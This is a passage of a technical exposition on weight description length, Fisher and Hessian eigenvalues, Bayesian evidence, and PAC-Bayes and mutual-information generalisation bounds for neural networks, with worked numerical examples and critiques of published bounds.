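The information in the weights at level β is the value of KL(Q || P) for the Q that minimises this cost. One nat of description counts as β nats of training loss, and with β = 1 the cost is the length of Hinton and van Camp's message. P can be any distribution that is fixed before anyone sees the data. Achille and colleagues avoid the words "prior" and "posterior" for P and Q because neither has to come from Bayes' rule. The trained network has one fixed set of weights, and the noise is used only to measure how precisely they need to be specified.

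Theory predicts the effect of β when labels are random. N random labels in K classes contain N log K nats and no pattern, so a network can lower its total loss by one nat only by storing about one nat in its weights. Doing so lowers the penalised loss only if β is below 1. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, trained a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with random labels while penalising the information in its weights. As predicted, the network switched sharply from memorising to underfitting as β increased. The information needed to fit random labels grew linearly with the number of examples. For real labels, it levelled off at a value that depended on the data set, and test accuracy was higher near β = 1.

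The 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 contain at most 50,000 × log 10 ≈ 115,000 nats of information. If describing the weights takes more than that, we cannot rule out from the description length alone that the network has memorised every label. Achille and colleagues concede that the description of millions of weights is usually far longer than this, and they care more about how the information in the weights changes with β than about its absolute value.

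### The cost with Gaussian noise

The information has a closed form if P is N(0, s0² I), Q is N(w*, Σ) with w* at a minimum of the training loss, and the noise is small enough for a second-order expansion. The gradient is zero at w*, so

E_Q[ N L(w) ] ≈ N L(w*) + (N/2) tr(HΣ)

Achille and colleagues then replace H with F, which is close to H if the network fits its training data well. F is still the safer choice when the fit is poorer, because if H had a negative eigenvalue, adding noise could lower the estimated loss without limit.

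The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is

KL(Q || P) = (1/2) [ ||w*||²/s0² + tr(Σ)/s0² − log det Σ + d log s0² − d ]

At β = 1 the parts of the total cost that depend on Σ are (1/2) tr[(NF + I/s0²)Σ] − (1/2) log det Σ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ = (NF + I/s0²)^-1

Along the i-th eigenvector of F the variance of the noise is s0²/(1 + a_i), where a_i = N s0² f_i. The number a_i compares the precision that the data give to this direction, N f_i, with the precision that P already had, 1/s0². Substituting Σ back into the KL divergence gives the information in the weights:

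KL(Q || P) = ||w*||²/(2 s0²) + (1/2) Σ_i [ log(1 + a_i) + 1/(1 + a_i) − 1 ]

For any other β, a_i/β takes the place of a_i.

The expansion that Achille and colleagues print omits a factor of one half, which halves the noise variance along stiff directions and adds about 0.35 nats for each of them. Their formula also subtracts d where it should subtract d/2, so when F and w* are both zero it gives a negative KL divergence, which is impossible.

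The expansion is a more serious weakness. Achille and colleagues justify it by taking β small, so that the noisy weights stay close to w*. This works for stiff directions, but along a direction with f_i = 0 the noise has variance s0² whatever β is. The expansion is therefore least reliable where the noise is largest, which is consistent with the harm that null-space noise did to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' game-playing agent. Hinton and van Camp had already objected that approximations which need small noise defeat the purpose of allowing very noisy weights. They used only networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, for which they could compute the expected squared error without such an approximation.

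### Five eigenvalues

Take N = 10,000, s0 = 1 and a model with five weights.

| Eigenvalue f_i | a_i | Standard deviation of the noise | Cost (nats) | a_i/(1 + a_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.105 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.813 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.097 | 0.500 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The directions together contribute 6.01 nats to the description length, and the size of the weights adds another ||w*||²/2. The stiffest direction accounts for two thirds of the 6.01 nats, and the last two together contribute almost nothing.

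The last column comes from MacKay's 1992 paper *Bayesian Interpolation*, on fitting curves to noisy data. Its sum, γ, is the effective number of parameters that the data determine, here about 2.5 out of 5. MacKay showed that a fitted model absorbs about one unit of noise for each well-determined parameter and almost none for the others. The model's squared errors, in units of the noise variance, should therefore add up to about N − γ, whereas the usual correction, which counts every parameter, gives N − d.

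For a linear model fitted with a Gaussian prior on the weights, replacing d with γ corrects the d/N formula, so the gap on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is γ/N. In the two-weight regression of the first section, plain least squares had a gap of 2/10,000 nats, half of it from a weight that the data barely determined. With a prior of standard deviation 0.1 on both weights, a_1 is 100 and a_2 is 0.01, so γ is 1.00 and the gap falls to 1/10,000 nats.

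Description length and the number of effective parameters measure different things, though. Eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 each count as almost exactly one effective parameter in the table, but the first adds more than twice as many nats to the description length. An eigenvalue can never contribute more than 1 to γ, while the number of nats it adds keeps growing with its logarithm.

The term ||w*||²/(2 s0²) can easily be much larger than all of this. In a network with 10 million weights of typical size s0, it comes to 5 million nats, more than forty times the information in the CIFAR-10 labels. Sloppy directions contribute as much to it as stiff ones. Centring P on the initial weights helps, because the term then depends on how far training moved the weights, and gradient descent hardly moves them along sloppy directions.

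### The Laplace approximation and the evidence

Σ also appears in Bayesian statistics. If P is a true prior, the posterior density of the weights is proportional to P(w) exp(−N L(w)). The second derivatives of its negative logarithm form the matrix NH + I/s0². Laplace's approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, with the inverse of that matrix as its covariance. If F replaces H, this covariance equals Σ.

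The peak of the posterior is slightly closer to zero than the minimum of the training loss. MacKay's formula for linear models multiplies the i-th component of the best fit by a_i/(1 + a_i), so a stiff component keeps nearly its full value while an unconstrained one goes to zero.

The covariances agree because the exact posterior is the distribution Q that minimises C_β at β = 1. This minimum cost is the negative logarithm of the evidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels after averaging over weights drawn from P. Honkela and Valpola (2004) point out in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* that one can read the cost of any other Q either as a message length or as a bound on the evidence.

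With the Gaussian Q, the extra training loss caused by the noise is γ/2. This cancels against a matching term in the KL divergence and leaves

total cost ≈ N L(w*) + ||w*||²/(2 s0²) + (1/2) Σ_i log(1 + a_i)

If w* is the peak of the posterior, this is Laplace's formula for the negative log evidence. *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of the log-determinant of a Hessian that includes the prior. The formula requires this Hessian to be positive definite at the peak, and NF + I/s0² always is, even if F has zero eigenvalues.

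In the example with five eigenvalues, the last sum is 7.26 nats, with 6.01 for the description and 1.25 for the extra training loss. MacKay interprets this kind of term as an "Occam factor", which multiplies the best-fit likelihood and penalises unneeded flexibility. For a single weight with a uniform prior, the factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. Here, leaving aside the term for the size of the weights, it is about 1/1,400, as if the model had consisted of 1,400 equally plausible submodels and the data had eliminated all but one.

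The same year, MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* applied the method to small neural networks. The evidence correlated well with generalisation when the model suited the problem. This result therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, which includes P.

### Widening the prior

The choice matters even when P is very wide, because for large s0 each constrained direction contributes about log s0 + (1/2) log(N f_i) nats, which grows without limit as s0 increases. Every tenfold increase in s0 adds 2.3 nats per constrained direction. With the five eigenvalues above, the total rises from 6.0 nats at s0 = 1 to 12.4 at s0 = 10 and 21.0 at s0 = 100. The term for the size of the weights shrinks towards zero, but not by enough to offset this growth. In terms of messages, locating a weight to within 0.01 takes more digits if it could lie anywhere between −100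 and 100 than if it had to lie between −1 and 1.

The direction with a zero eigenvalue costs nothing at any width. The noise along it simply spreads out with P.

Achille and colleagues note that as s0 goes to infinity, only the log-determinant of F seems to matter, since the diverging part does not depend on Q. That part cancels when one compares two networks with the same number of constrained directions, but it remains in bounds on test error, which they warn become vacuous in this limit.

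MacKay estimated the width from the data by maximising the evidence. The evidence is highest where ||w*||²/s0² = γ, so the best s0² is the total squared size of the weights divided by the effective number of parameters. The paper demonstrates this by fitting a curve with 60 basis functions. At a penalty strength of 6,000 the curve was too smooth to follow the data, and at a very small value it oscillated wildly and fitted the noise. The evidence was highest at a penalty strength of 2.5, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 5.0.

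MacKay admits that this seems like choosing the prior after seeing the data, but defends it as an approximation to averaging over all possible widths, which is valid if the evidence has a sharp peak. Hinton and van Camp also fit P to the data and call it "a funny kind of prior". They ignore the bits needed to send its mean and variance, which matters little because these are only two numbers in a long message. A PAC-Bayes bound is stricter, because P must not depend on the training sample unless the bound includes a correction for the choice.

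### Rissanen's stochastic complexity

In 1996 Rissanen used Fisher information to derive a code length, the stochastic complexity, that needs no separate choice of prior. For a model with d parameters and maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ, it is approximately

−log p(data | ŵ) + (d/2) log(N/2π) + log ∫ √det F(w) dw

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, explains that the two penalty terms approximate the logarithm of a sum. The sum adds up the likelihoods the model achieves when fitted separately to each data set that could have occurred, so it is large for a model flexible enough to fit anything. For 100 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the approximation gives 2.53 nats and the exact value is 2.58.

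The integral measures roughly how many distinguishable distributions the model contains, and this can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Cueva compares two economic theories of choice under risk with two parameters each. In the first, expected utility, both parameters affect the curvature of the same function, so they partly duplicate each other, while in the second they control different features. The complexity penalty is 1.88 nats for the first theory and 5.12 nats for the second. In simulations where expected utility was the true model, two standard criteria that only count parameters selected it 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the description length selected it 99 per cent of the time.

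Laplace's method also gives Rissanen's formula when the prior is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √det F(w). The precision of the trained weights adds (1/2) log det F to the description length, and the prior density at the same point adds −(1/2) log det F. These terms cancel, so F enters only through the integral over all possible weights. By this criterion, a flat minimum and a sharp minimum of the same network with the same training loss have the same description length, which is awkward for the idea that flat minima are simple. The shorter description that the Gaussian formula gives flat minima therefore depends on choosing P without regard to F.

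The approximation has conditions that neural networks violate. The maximum-likelihood estimates must obey the central limit theorem, and the integral must be finite. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) states the result for a compact set of parameters and derives corrections in powers of 1/N. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* says that even the basic expansion "should be used with care". If F is computed from the training inputs and d exceeds N(K − 1), F has zero eigenvalues at every setting of the weights, so its determinant is zero everywhere and the logarithm of the integral is minus infinity. For 10 million weights and 50,000 examples, the middle term is 45 million nats. The theory of singular models replaces that term's coefficient, d/2, with a smaller one called the learning coefficient.

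### Traces measured in ResNet-18

Achille and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, finds weights with low information without an explicit penalty on information. They say it behaves as if it minimised L(w) + (T/2) log det F(w), where T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches make the gradients noisier and strengthen the bias towards flat regions. The argument relies on a formula for how long noise takes to push the weights out of a minimum. The formula assumes equal noise in all directions, but the noise in stochastic gradient descent is unequal, so they rely on later work that extends the formula. *Representation Learning, Information Theory and Control* (2019), a set of lecture slides that presents the same argument, warns that "the claims are not proved".

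The CIFAR-10 experiments in the previous section used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The trace of F was lower with smaller batches and with fewer classes. Both trends agree with the theory, but they have other possible explanations. Over the same 30 epochs, a smaller batch means more updates. A subset with fewer classes also has fewer images and is easier to classify.

Neither experiment tests a bound, because the results include the trace but not the KL term for the weights or a generalisation gap. The trace is also a poor substitute for the KL term. With N = 10,000 and s0 = 1, a single eigenvalue of 1 gives a KL term of 4.1 nats, while ten thousand eigenvalues of 0.0001 have the same trace but give 966 nats.

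## PAC-Bayes bounds that use the Fisher matrix or the Hessian

The PAC-Bayes theorem (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester proved in the late 1990s, turns the description length of the weights into a guarantee on test error. For a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q, the theorem bounds the error on new data in terms of the training error and KL(Q || P). A bound can use the Fisher matrix or the Hessian in Q, which may depend on the training sample in any way, or in P, which must not depend on it. At least one published bound is invalid because its P depends on the training sample.

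### The theorem and its conditions

Write e(w) for the expected loss of the weights w on new data and ê(w) for their average loss on the N training examples. Let e(Q) and ê(Q) be the averages of these two quantities over weights drawn from Q. Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, gives a modern version of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution Q satisfies

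kl(ê(Q) || e(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q || P) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N

Lower-case kl(q || p) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. It is at least 2(p − q)², which gives a weaker but more readable version:

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( [ KL(Q || P) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / (2N) )

The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, which is true of the error rate but not of cross-entropy. P must be chosen without using the training sample. The guarantee applies to the randomised network, which draws new weights for each prediction, not to the single set of weights w* that training produced.

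The proof is short. Take one fixed w. Its losses on the training examples are N independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean e(w), so ê(w) rarely strays far from e(w). More exactly, the average of exp(N kl(ê(w) || e(w))) over training sets is at most 2√N. Now average over w drawn from P as well. Because P does not depend on the training set, the two averages can trade places, and the result is still at most 2√N. A positive quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ (Markov's inequality), so with probability at least 1 − δ the training set satisfies

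E_{w ~ P} exp( N kl(ê(w) || e(w)) ) ≤ 2√N/δ

The last step replaces P with Q. For any function φ of the weights, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q || P) + ln E_P[exp φ]. Setting φ to N kl(ê(w) || e(w)) shows that its average under Q is at most KL(Q || P) + ln(2√N/δ). Since kl is convex, the divergence between the averages ê(Q) and e(Q) is no larger than the average divergence, and the theorem follows. This step works for every Q at once, so one can choose Q after seeing the data. P must not depend on the data, because the proof swaps the order of the averages over P and over datasets.

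### From nats to error rates

The model with five eigenvalues in the previous section had N = 10,000 and s0 = 1, and its five directions contributed 6.01 nats. If ||w*||² is 5, the size of the weights adds 2.5 nats, so KL(Q || P) is about 8.5. For δ = 0.05, the confidence term ln(2√N/δ) is 8.3. The gap is then at most √(16.8/20,000) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points of error. If the KL divergence were zero, the bound would still be 0.020, so most of the bound comes from the confidence term for a model this small.

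The first version of the theorem is much stronger if the randomised model makes few training errors. If it makes none, kl(0 || p) equals −ln(1 − p), and the bound on the test error drops from 2.9 per cent to 0.17 per cent.

At the other extreme, the square root reaches 1 when the KL divergence is close to 2N, here 20,000 nats, and the bound becomes vacuous whatever the training error is. A classifier's bound stops being useful before it reaches 1, once it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/K for K balanced classes. With zero training error and the confidence term left out, the first version gives an error rate of at most 1 − exp(−KL/N), which equals 1 − 1/K when the KL divergence is N ln K. N labels from balanced classes also contain N ln K nats, so the theorem is informative only if the weights take fewer nats to describe than the training labels. For CIFAR-10,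 that means fewer than 115,000 nats.

Large networks easily exceed this limit. In *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*, Džiugaitė, Roy and colleagues (2019) explain that the KL divergence is usually large because Q has to stay close to the trained weights while P is fixed. In Vashishtha's MNIST experiments, with networks of 7,850 to 4.2 million weights, the standard bounds went above 940 per cent.

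### Optimising the noise numerically

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, published the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. John Langford and Rich Caruana had earlier obtained nonvacuous bounds for networks with two hidden units. They measured how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose by about 1 per cent, and set the noise on that weight to match. Most single weights in a large network have a negligible effect, so Dziugaite and Roy optimised all the weights and noise levels together by gradient descent on the bound.

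The task was to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. Q was a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight, and its mean started at the trained weights. After 200,000 optimisation steps, Dziugaite and Roy estimated ê(Q) from 150,000 random draws of the weights from Q and allowed for the error in that estimate.

They centred P on the random initial weights, which is allowed because those weights are set before training. This gave much tighter bounds than centring it on zero. One reason is that the hidden units of a network can swap places without changing its output. A layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings, and specifying one of them takes about 3,240 nats. The initial weights already determine most of that ordering.

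The width of P was harder to choose because the best value depends on the data. Dziugaite and Roy allowed only the variances 0.1 × e^(−j/100) for whole numbers j, and gave each a share of the total failure probability δ. The theorem then holds for all these variances at once, so one can pick the best afterwards. At e^(−6), the variance where their optimisation started, allowing this choice adds only about 12 nats to the bound.

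| Hidden layers | Weights | KL (nats) | Bound on error | Test error of the randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,601 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 600, 600 | 832,201 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,192,801 | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,401 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 600, random labels | 471,601 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

For the smallest network in the table, 5,144 nats over 55,000 examples is 0.094 nats per example. The randomised network's training error was 2.8 per cent, and solving kl(0.028 || p) = 0.094 gives the 16.1 per cent in the table. The square-root version would have given 24.5 per cent.

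The 55,000 two-class labels contain about 38,000 nats. The networks trained on true labels need less than a quarter of that, while the one trained on random labels needs five times as much. The square-root term in the random-label network's bound is 1.352, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The method therefore separates learning from memorising. The bound also grows slowly with network size, rising from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent when the number of weights increases fivefold. It is still loose, because a bound computed from held-out images would be around 3 per cent.

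The optimisation never computes a Fisher matrix, but it involves the same trade-off that produced the Gaussian cost, which favours putting more noise on less sensitive weights. Because the noise on each weight is independent, the optimisation can't exploit sloppy combinations of weights. Suppose 100 weights affect the output in exactly the same way, each with N s0² F_ii = 100. Noise shaped by the full Fisher matrix is constrained in only one direction, and the total cost (description plus extra training loss) is (1/2) ln(1 + 10,000) ≈ 4.6 nats. With independent noise, the total is 100 × (1/2) ln(101) ≈ 231 nats. Dziugaite and Roy mention the same weakness and suggest modelling the correlations within small groups of highly dependent weights.

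### An analytic bound from a sloppy Hessian

Yang and colleagues used the full Hessian to write the bound as a formula. They took P to be a Gaussian with variance s0² and Q to be a Gaussian that is narrow along stiff directions and has nearly the same variance as P along sloppy ones. For a two-layer MNIST network with 600 hidden units, they obtained a bound of 0.32.

*Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) restates the formula, which contains the squared distance from the centre of P to the trained weights, a sum of logarithms over the stiff eigenvalues, and a term 2/κ for all the remaining ones. Beyond the stiff directions, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a factor of at least e^κ. In the Gaussian case, each sloppy direction adds less than a_i/2 to the total, and the a_i shrink at least geometrically, so even millions of sloppy directions add a limited amount.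 Small eigenvalues would not be enough without this decay, since ten thousand equal eigenvalues of 0.0001 added 966 nats in the earlier example.

The formula leads to a definition of effective dimension, the number of Hessian eigenvalues with

|h_i| ≥ 1/(2(N − 1) s0²)

The count uses absolute values because the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Ignoring a factor of 2, a direction reaches the threshold when the data determine it as precisely as P does. In the five-eigenvalue example, the count is 3, while MacKay's γ is 2.5 because it counts partly determined directions as fractions. Yang and colleagues found an effective dimension of about 2,500 in a network with 0.8 million weights, or 0.3 per cent of the number of weights.

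According to Chen and colleagues, the bound is of the order p/N + √(p/N), where p is the effective dimension and N is the number of training examples. With 2,500 effective dimensions and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the two terms are about 0.04 and 0.20, so the square root accounts for most of the bound.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues described their bound as the only analytical nonvacuous bound for deep networks. The announcement of a talk by Chaudhari, in ISI's *Seminars and Events*, adds the qualification that it does not use compression. The bound meets the condition on P as long as the centre and width of P come from outside the training sample and the Hessian at the trained weights affects only Q. A closed formula needs a quadratic approximation of the training loss, but this approximation is unreliable for the wide noise along sloppy directions. Dziugaite and Roy avoided the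 problem by measuring the randomised network's training error directly.

### The link with Bayesian evidence

Chen and colleagues drop the square root from the theorem and call the result a looser version. For values below 1, however, removing a square root makes the bound smaller, so the step is safe only if the training error is close to zero. A version without the root that holds for any training error follows from the inequality kl(q || p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for p > q:

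e(Q) ≤ 2 ê(Q) + 2 [ KL(Q || P) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N

Apart from the confidence term, the right-hand side is 2/N times the sum N ê(Q) + KL(Q || P). If we replace ê with the cross-entropy loss L, this sum becomes the message length from the previous section. The message length is smallest when Q is the Bayesian posterior, and its minimum is −ln Z, where Z is the evidence. Germain and colleagues drew this connection in 2016.

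Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. It does apply to the error rate, and the two are related. When a network picks the wrong class, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by ln 2, and for weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior

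e(Q) ≤ (2/ln 2) × (−ln Z)/N + 2 ln(2√N/δ)/N

With N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a negative log evidence of 0.05 nats per label, the error rate is at most about 15 per cent.

Choosing the model with the highest evidence therefore also minimises a valid bound on test error, provided that each model's prior is fixed in advance. MacKay's method violates that condition because it fits the width of the prior to the data. Choosing the width from a grid fixed in advance, as Dziugaite and Roy do, satisfies the condition and loosens the bound only slightly. Chen and colleagues go further and choose the prior's precision from the Hessian's eigenvalues at the trained weights. In a footnote they concede that this may not seem appropriate, and suggest estimating the eigenvalues from held-out samples.

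### Priors shaped by the Fisher matrix

Yang and colleagues also used the Fisher matrix to design the prior P. They observed that training moves the weights mainly along stiff directions, built priors around this observation, and numerically optimised the resulting bounds, which they report are accurate. This result is separate from the analytic 0.32, which depends on the Hessian's spectrum and not on a special prior.

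An example shows how much such a prior can help. Suppose training moves the weights by a total squared distance of 100, spread over 2,500 stiff directions, and P has a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The distance term is then 100/(2 × 0.01) = 5,000 nats. Raising the variance of P to 0.04 along only those directions reduces the term to 1,250 nats. The wider prior also adds (1/2) ln 4 ≈ 0.69 nats for each of the 2,500 directions, about 1,730 in total, so the net reduction is roughly 2,000 nats. Widening P in every direction would not give such a clear reduction, because the noise would also widen along millions of sloppy directions, where large moves can damage the network.

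Whether a Fisher-shaped prior is legitimate depends on where the matrix comes from. One safe method is to set aside part of the data, train on it, and compute the centre and shape of P from the result. The theorem then applies to the remaining examples, so N and ê(Q) are computed from those alone, though Q can depend on all the data. Suppose half of Dziugaite and Roy's images went into the prior and the KL divergence fell from 5,144 to 500 nats. If the training error stayed at 2.8 per cent, the bound would fall from 16.1 to about 7 per cent, even though N had halved.

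Data-dependent priors of this kind give tighter certificates but explain less about why the network generalises. If the network has learned nearly everything from the first half of the data, Q barely differs from P, and the bound amounts to testing a finished network on the second half. The KL divergence is then low because the second half added little, which doesn't explain why the first half was enough.

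A prior can also use F without any labels, because once the weights are fixed, F depends on the data only through the inputs. For example, one can compute F at the initial weights from a separate set of unlabelled images. P may even use the exact F at the initial weights, which is defined by the true distribution of inputs, because that matrix does not depend on the training sample. In practice, nobody knows the exact matrix, so the KL divergence has to be estimated.

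The prior P cannot be built from the training inputs, even without their labels. The theorem could still hold if the inputs were treated as fixed, but it would then cover only new labels for the same images. F at the trained weights also depends on the training labels, because the weights do, so it can be used to construct Q but not P.

### The determinant of the Fisher matrix

Jia and Su (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, proposed to rank trained networks by ln det F at the minimum, with lower values predicting better generalisation. They use the observed Fisher information, which is the Hessian of the training loss and which equals F under their assumption of a perfect fit to smoothed labels. They support the ranking with a bound:

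E_Q[test loss] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + 2 √( [ 2 L_0 + 2A + ln(2N/δ) ] / (N − 1) )

A = (d/(4πe)) × V^(2/d) × π^(1/d) × exp( (ln det F)/d )

L_0 is the training loss at the minimum, and V is the volume of a small region around it. Jia and Su define this region as the connected set of weights around the minimum whose training loss is below a certain height. They derive the bound by applying the PAC-Bayes theorem with a P that is uniform over the region. A lower determinant makes A smaller and the bound tighter.

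This prior violates the theorem's main condition, because both its location and its shape come from the training sample. The volume V can be arbitrarily small, and A goes to zero as V shrinks, whatever the determinant is. In that limit, with N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and L_0 near zero, the gap would be at most 0.07 nats for any network with an isolated minimum.

Random labels are a counterexample to the bound. If the labels are coin flips, no network can have an expected cross-entropy below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on new data, so a network that has memorised its training labels has a generalisation gap of nearly 0.7 nats or more. The bound would still guarantee a small gap for this network.

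Two other conditions also fail. The theorem requires a bounded loss and a nonzero determinant, but cross-entropy is unbounded, and the determinant is always zero when the network has more than N(K − 1) weights. To handle the zero eigenvalues, Jia and Su imagine a larger training set and approximate its eigenvalues by the nonzero ones of the real set. This gives a practical score, but the theorem's conditions are still not met.

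A valid version would need a set of candidate regions fixed before training, with the failure probability split among them. Choosing the region that contains the trained weights would then add the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is again a description length for the weights. Without such a repair, the determinant is a heuristic score, and only experiments can show whether it predicts generalisation.

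### Linear models and the rank of the Fisher matrix

A model that is linear in its weights allows an exact calculation. Let its output be f_0(x) + J(x)w, with functions f_0 and J fixed in advance, and let the loss be half the squared error. Take P to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance s0², and let Q be centred on w* with covariance (NF + I/s0²)^-1. The loss is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the total-cost formula from the previous section holds without approximation. Its last term is half the sum of ln(1 + a_i), to which directions with zero eigenvalues contribute nothing. If F has rank r and the largest a_i is a_max, the sum is at most r ln(1 + a_max), however many weights the model has. To meet the condition on the loss, we cap it at 1, which can only lower it. The version of the theorem without a square root then gives a test loss of at most

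2 L(w*) + (1/N) [ r ln(1 + a_max) + ||w*||²/s0² + 2 ln(2√N/δ) ]

With N = 10,000 and a_max = 10,000, a rank of 100 adds 0.09 to the bound, and a rank of 1,000 adds 0.92, which makes the bound almost vacuous. For the bound to be useful, the rank must be far below the number of examples, so the gradients of different examples have to overlap heavily. Summing the actual logarithms gives a tighter result if most of the nonzero eigenvalues are small.

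If we trained a neural network, linearised it around the trained weights and used the resulting rank in this formula, the bound would be tight but invalid. The proof assumes that the loss of each fixed w is an average of independent terms, which fails here because J would depend on the training sample. Linearising around the initial weights would give a valid bound, but only for the linearised model, not the trained network.

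One way to keep the network nonlinear is to build the noise in two stages. The first stage moves the weights randomly along the curved surface on which all the training predictions, and therefore the training loss, stay the same. It spreads them about as widely as P does. The second stage adds a small amount of noise across the surface, limited by the Fisher matrix. The KL divergence should then grow with the number of nonzero Fisher eigenvalues, averaged over the surface, rather than with d. Only Q depends on the Fisher matrix, so the condition on P holds. This sketch assumes that the surface is smooth and that the noise does not overlap between different parts of it. Miani and colleagues (2026) formalised the approach in *Lower expected Fisher rank implies better PAC generalization*.

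In the second stage, noise whose covariance is the inverse of NF is a poor choice for the bound whenever some eigenvalues are small but not zero, even though it would seem the best choice because it disturbs the predictions equally in every direction. Along a direction with a_i = 0.01, this noise has 100 times the variance of P, which adds about 48 nats. Keeping the term I/s0² in the covariance reduces this to 0.005 nats, but the noise then depends on the choice of coordinates for the weights.

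### Trained weights, compression and large networks

All these guarantees apply to noisy weights, but people use the trained weights without noise. A standard way to extend them to the noiseless network uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If at least half of the random draws of the noise change every output by less than a quarter of some chosen margin on every possible input, then the error of the noiseless network is at most the share of training examples with a smaller margin than the chosen one, plus a KL term.

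Bounds of this type usually assume equal noise on all weights. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, instead shape the noise with a sensitivity matrix, which describes how much structured changes to the weights affect the outputs. Their bounds match or improve on earlier ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. The matrix is similar in purpose to F, but it has to control the worst input, while F averages over inputs. A weight direction that affects the output for only one image in a million has a small Fisher eigenvalue, but noise along it can still violate the margin condition.

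For large networks, compression has been more successful. P gives each possible compressed file a probability that falls exponentially with its length, and Q assigns all its probability to the trained network's compressed file. KL(Q || P) is then roughly the length of that file in nats, and the guarantee covers a single network without noise. By the N ln K rule, a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to fit into about 21 kilobytes, and one trained on ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, into about 1.6 megabytes. The supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* includes bounds for ImageNet and a proof that models cannot both be compressible and fit random labels.

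Sloppy directions make a network easier to compress, but the bound depends only on the length of the compressed file and the error of the compressed network. The Fisher matrix F could help decide what to round off, and an error in estimating it would make the bound looser but not invalid.

Generalisation is harder to bound for language models because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the usual loss is unbounded. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained nonvacuous bounds for GPT-2-sized models by treating whole documents as the examples, mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over tokens to cap the loss, and compressing the weights. In 2024 they extended the approach to models as large as LLaMA2-70B with token-level bounds. These results also rely on compression rather than the Fisher matrix.

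*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes generalisation bounds for deep networks as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to specific kinds of model. Its method trains a second, simpler model that has a tight guarantee, then measures on unlabelled data how often it disagrees with the large model. The large model can be wrong only where the simpler one is wrong or where the two differ. If the simpler model's error is at most 5 per cent and the disagreement at most 3 per cent, the large model's error is at most 8 per cent. The simpler model's guarantee can come from compressing the model or the training sample, or from PAC-Bayes. The method does not change the large model, and the bound does not use that model's weights or their Fisher matrix.

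Vashishtha reports stronger numbers, with certificates of 8.8 to 9.4 per cent on MNIST that do not depend on the number of weights. Vashishtha defines P and Q over data instead of weights and computes their KL divergence after dividing the data into a finite number of cells. Grouping outcomes into cells can only lower a KL divergence, so the computed value may be far below the one the theorem requires, and the certificates do not follow from the theorem. If the prior spreads its probability continuously over the possible data, the full divergence is infinite, because the posterior puts extra probability on the exact training points.

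## Mutual-information bounds and their relation to Fisher information

The KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on one training set and a chosen prior. If we average it over training sets and use the prior that minimises this average, it becomes the mutual information I(w;S), the information that the learned weights w contain about the training set S. The Fisher matrix determines this quantity almost exactly in some statistical models. For neural networks it gives only an approximation, and a generalisation bound that uses the approximation is no longer guaranteed to hold.

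### The Xu-Raginsky bound

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended earlier work by Russo and Zou and proved that

|average of e(w) − ê(w)| ≤ √( 2σ² I(w;S) / N )

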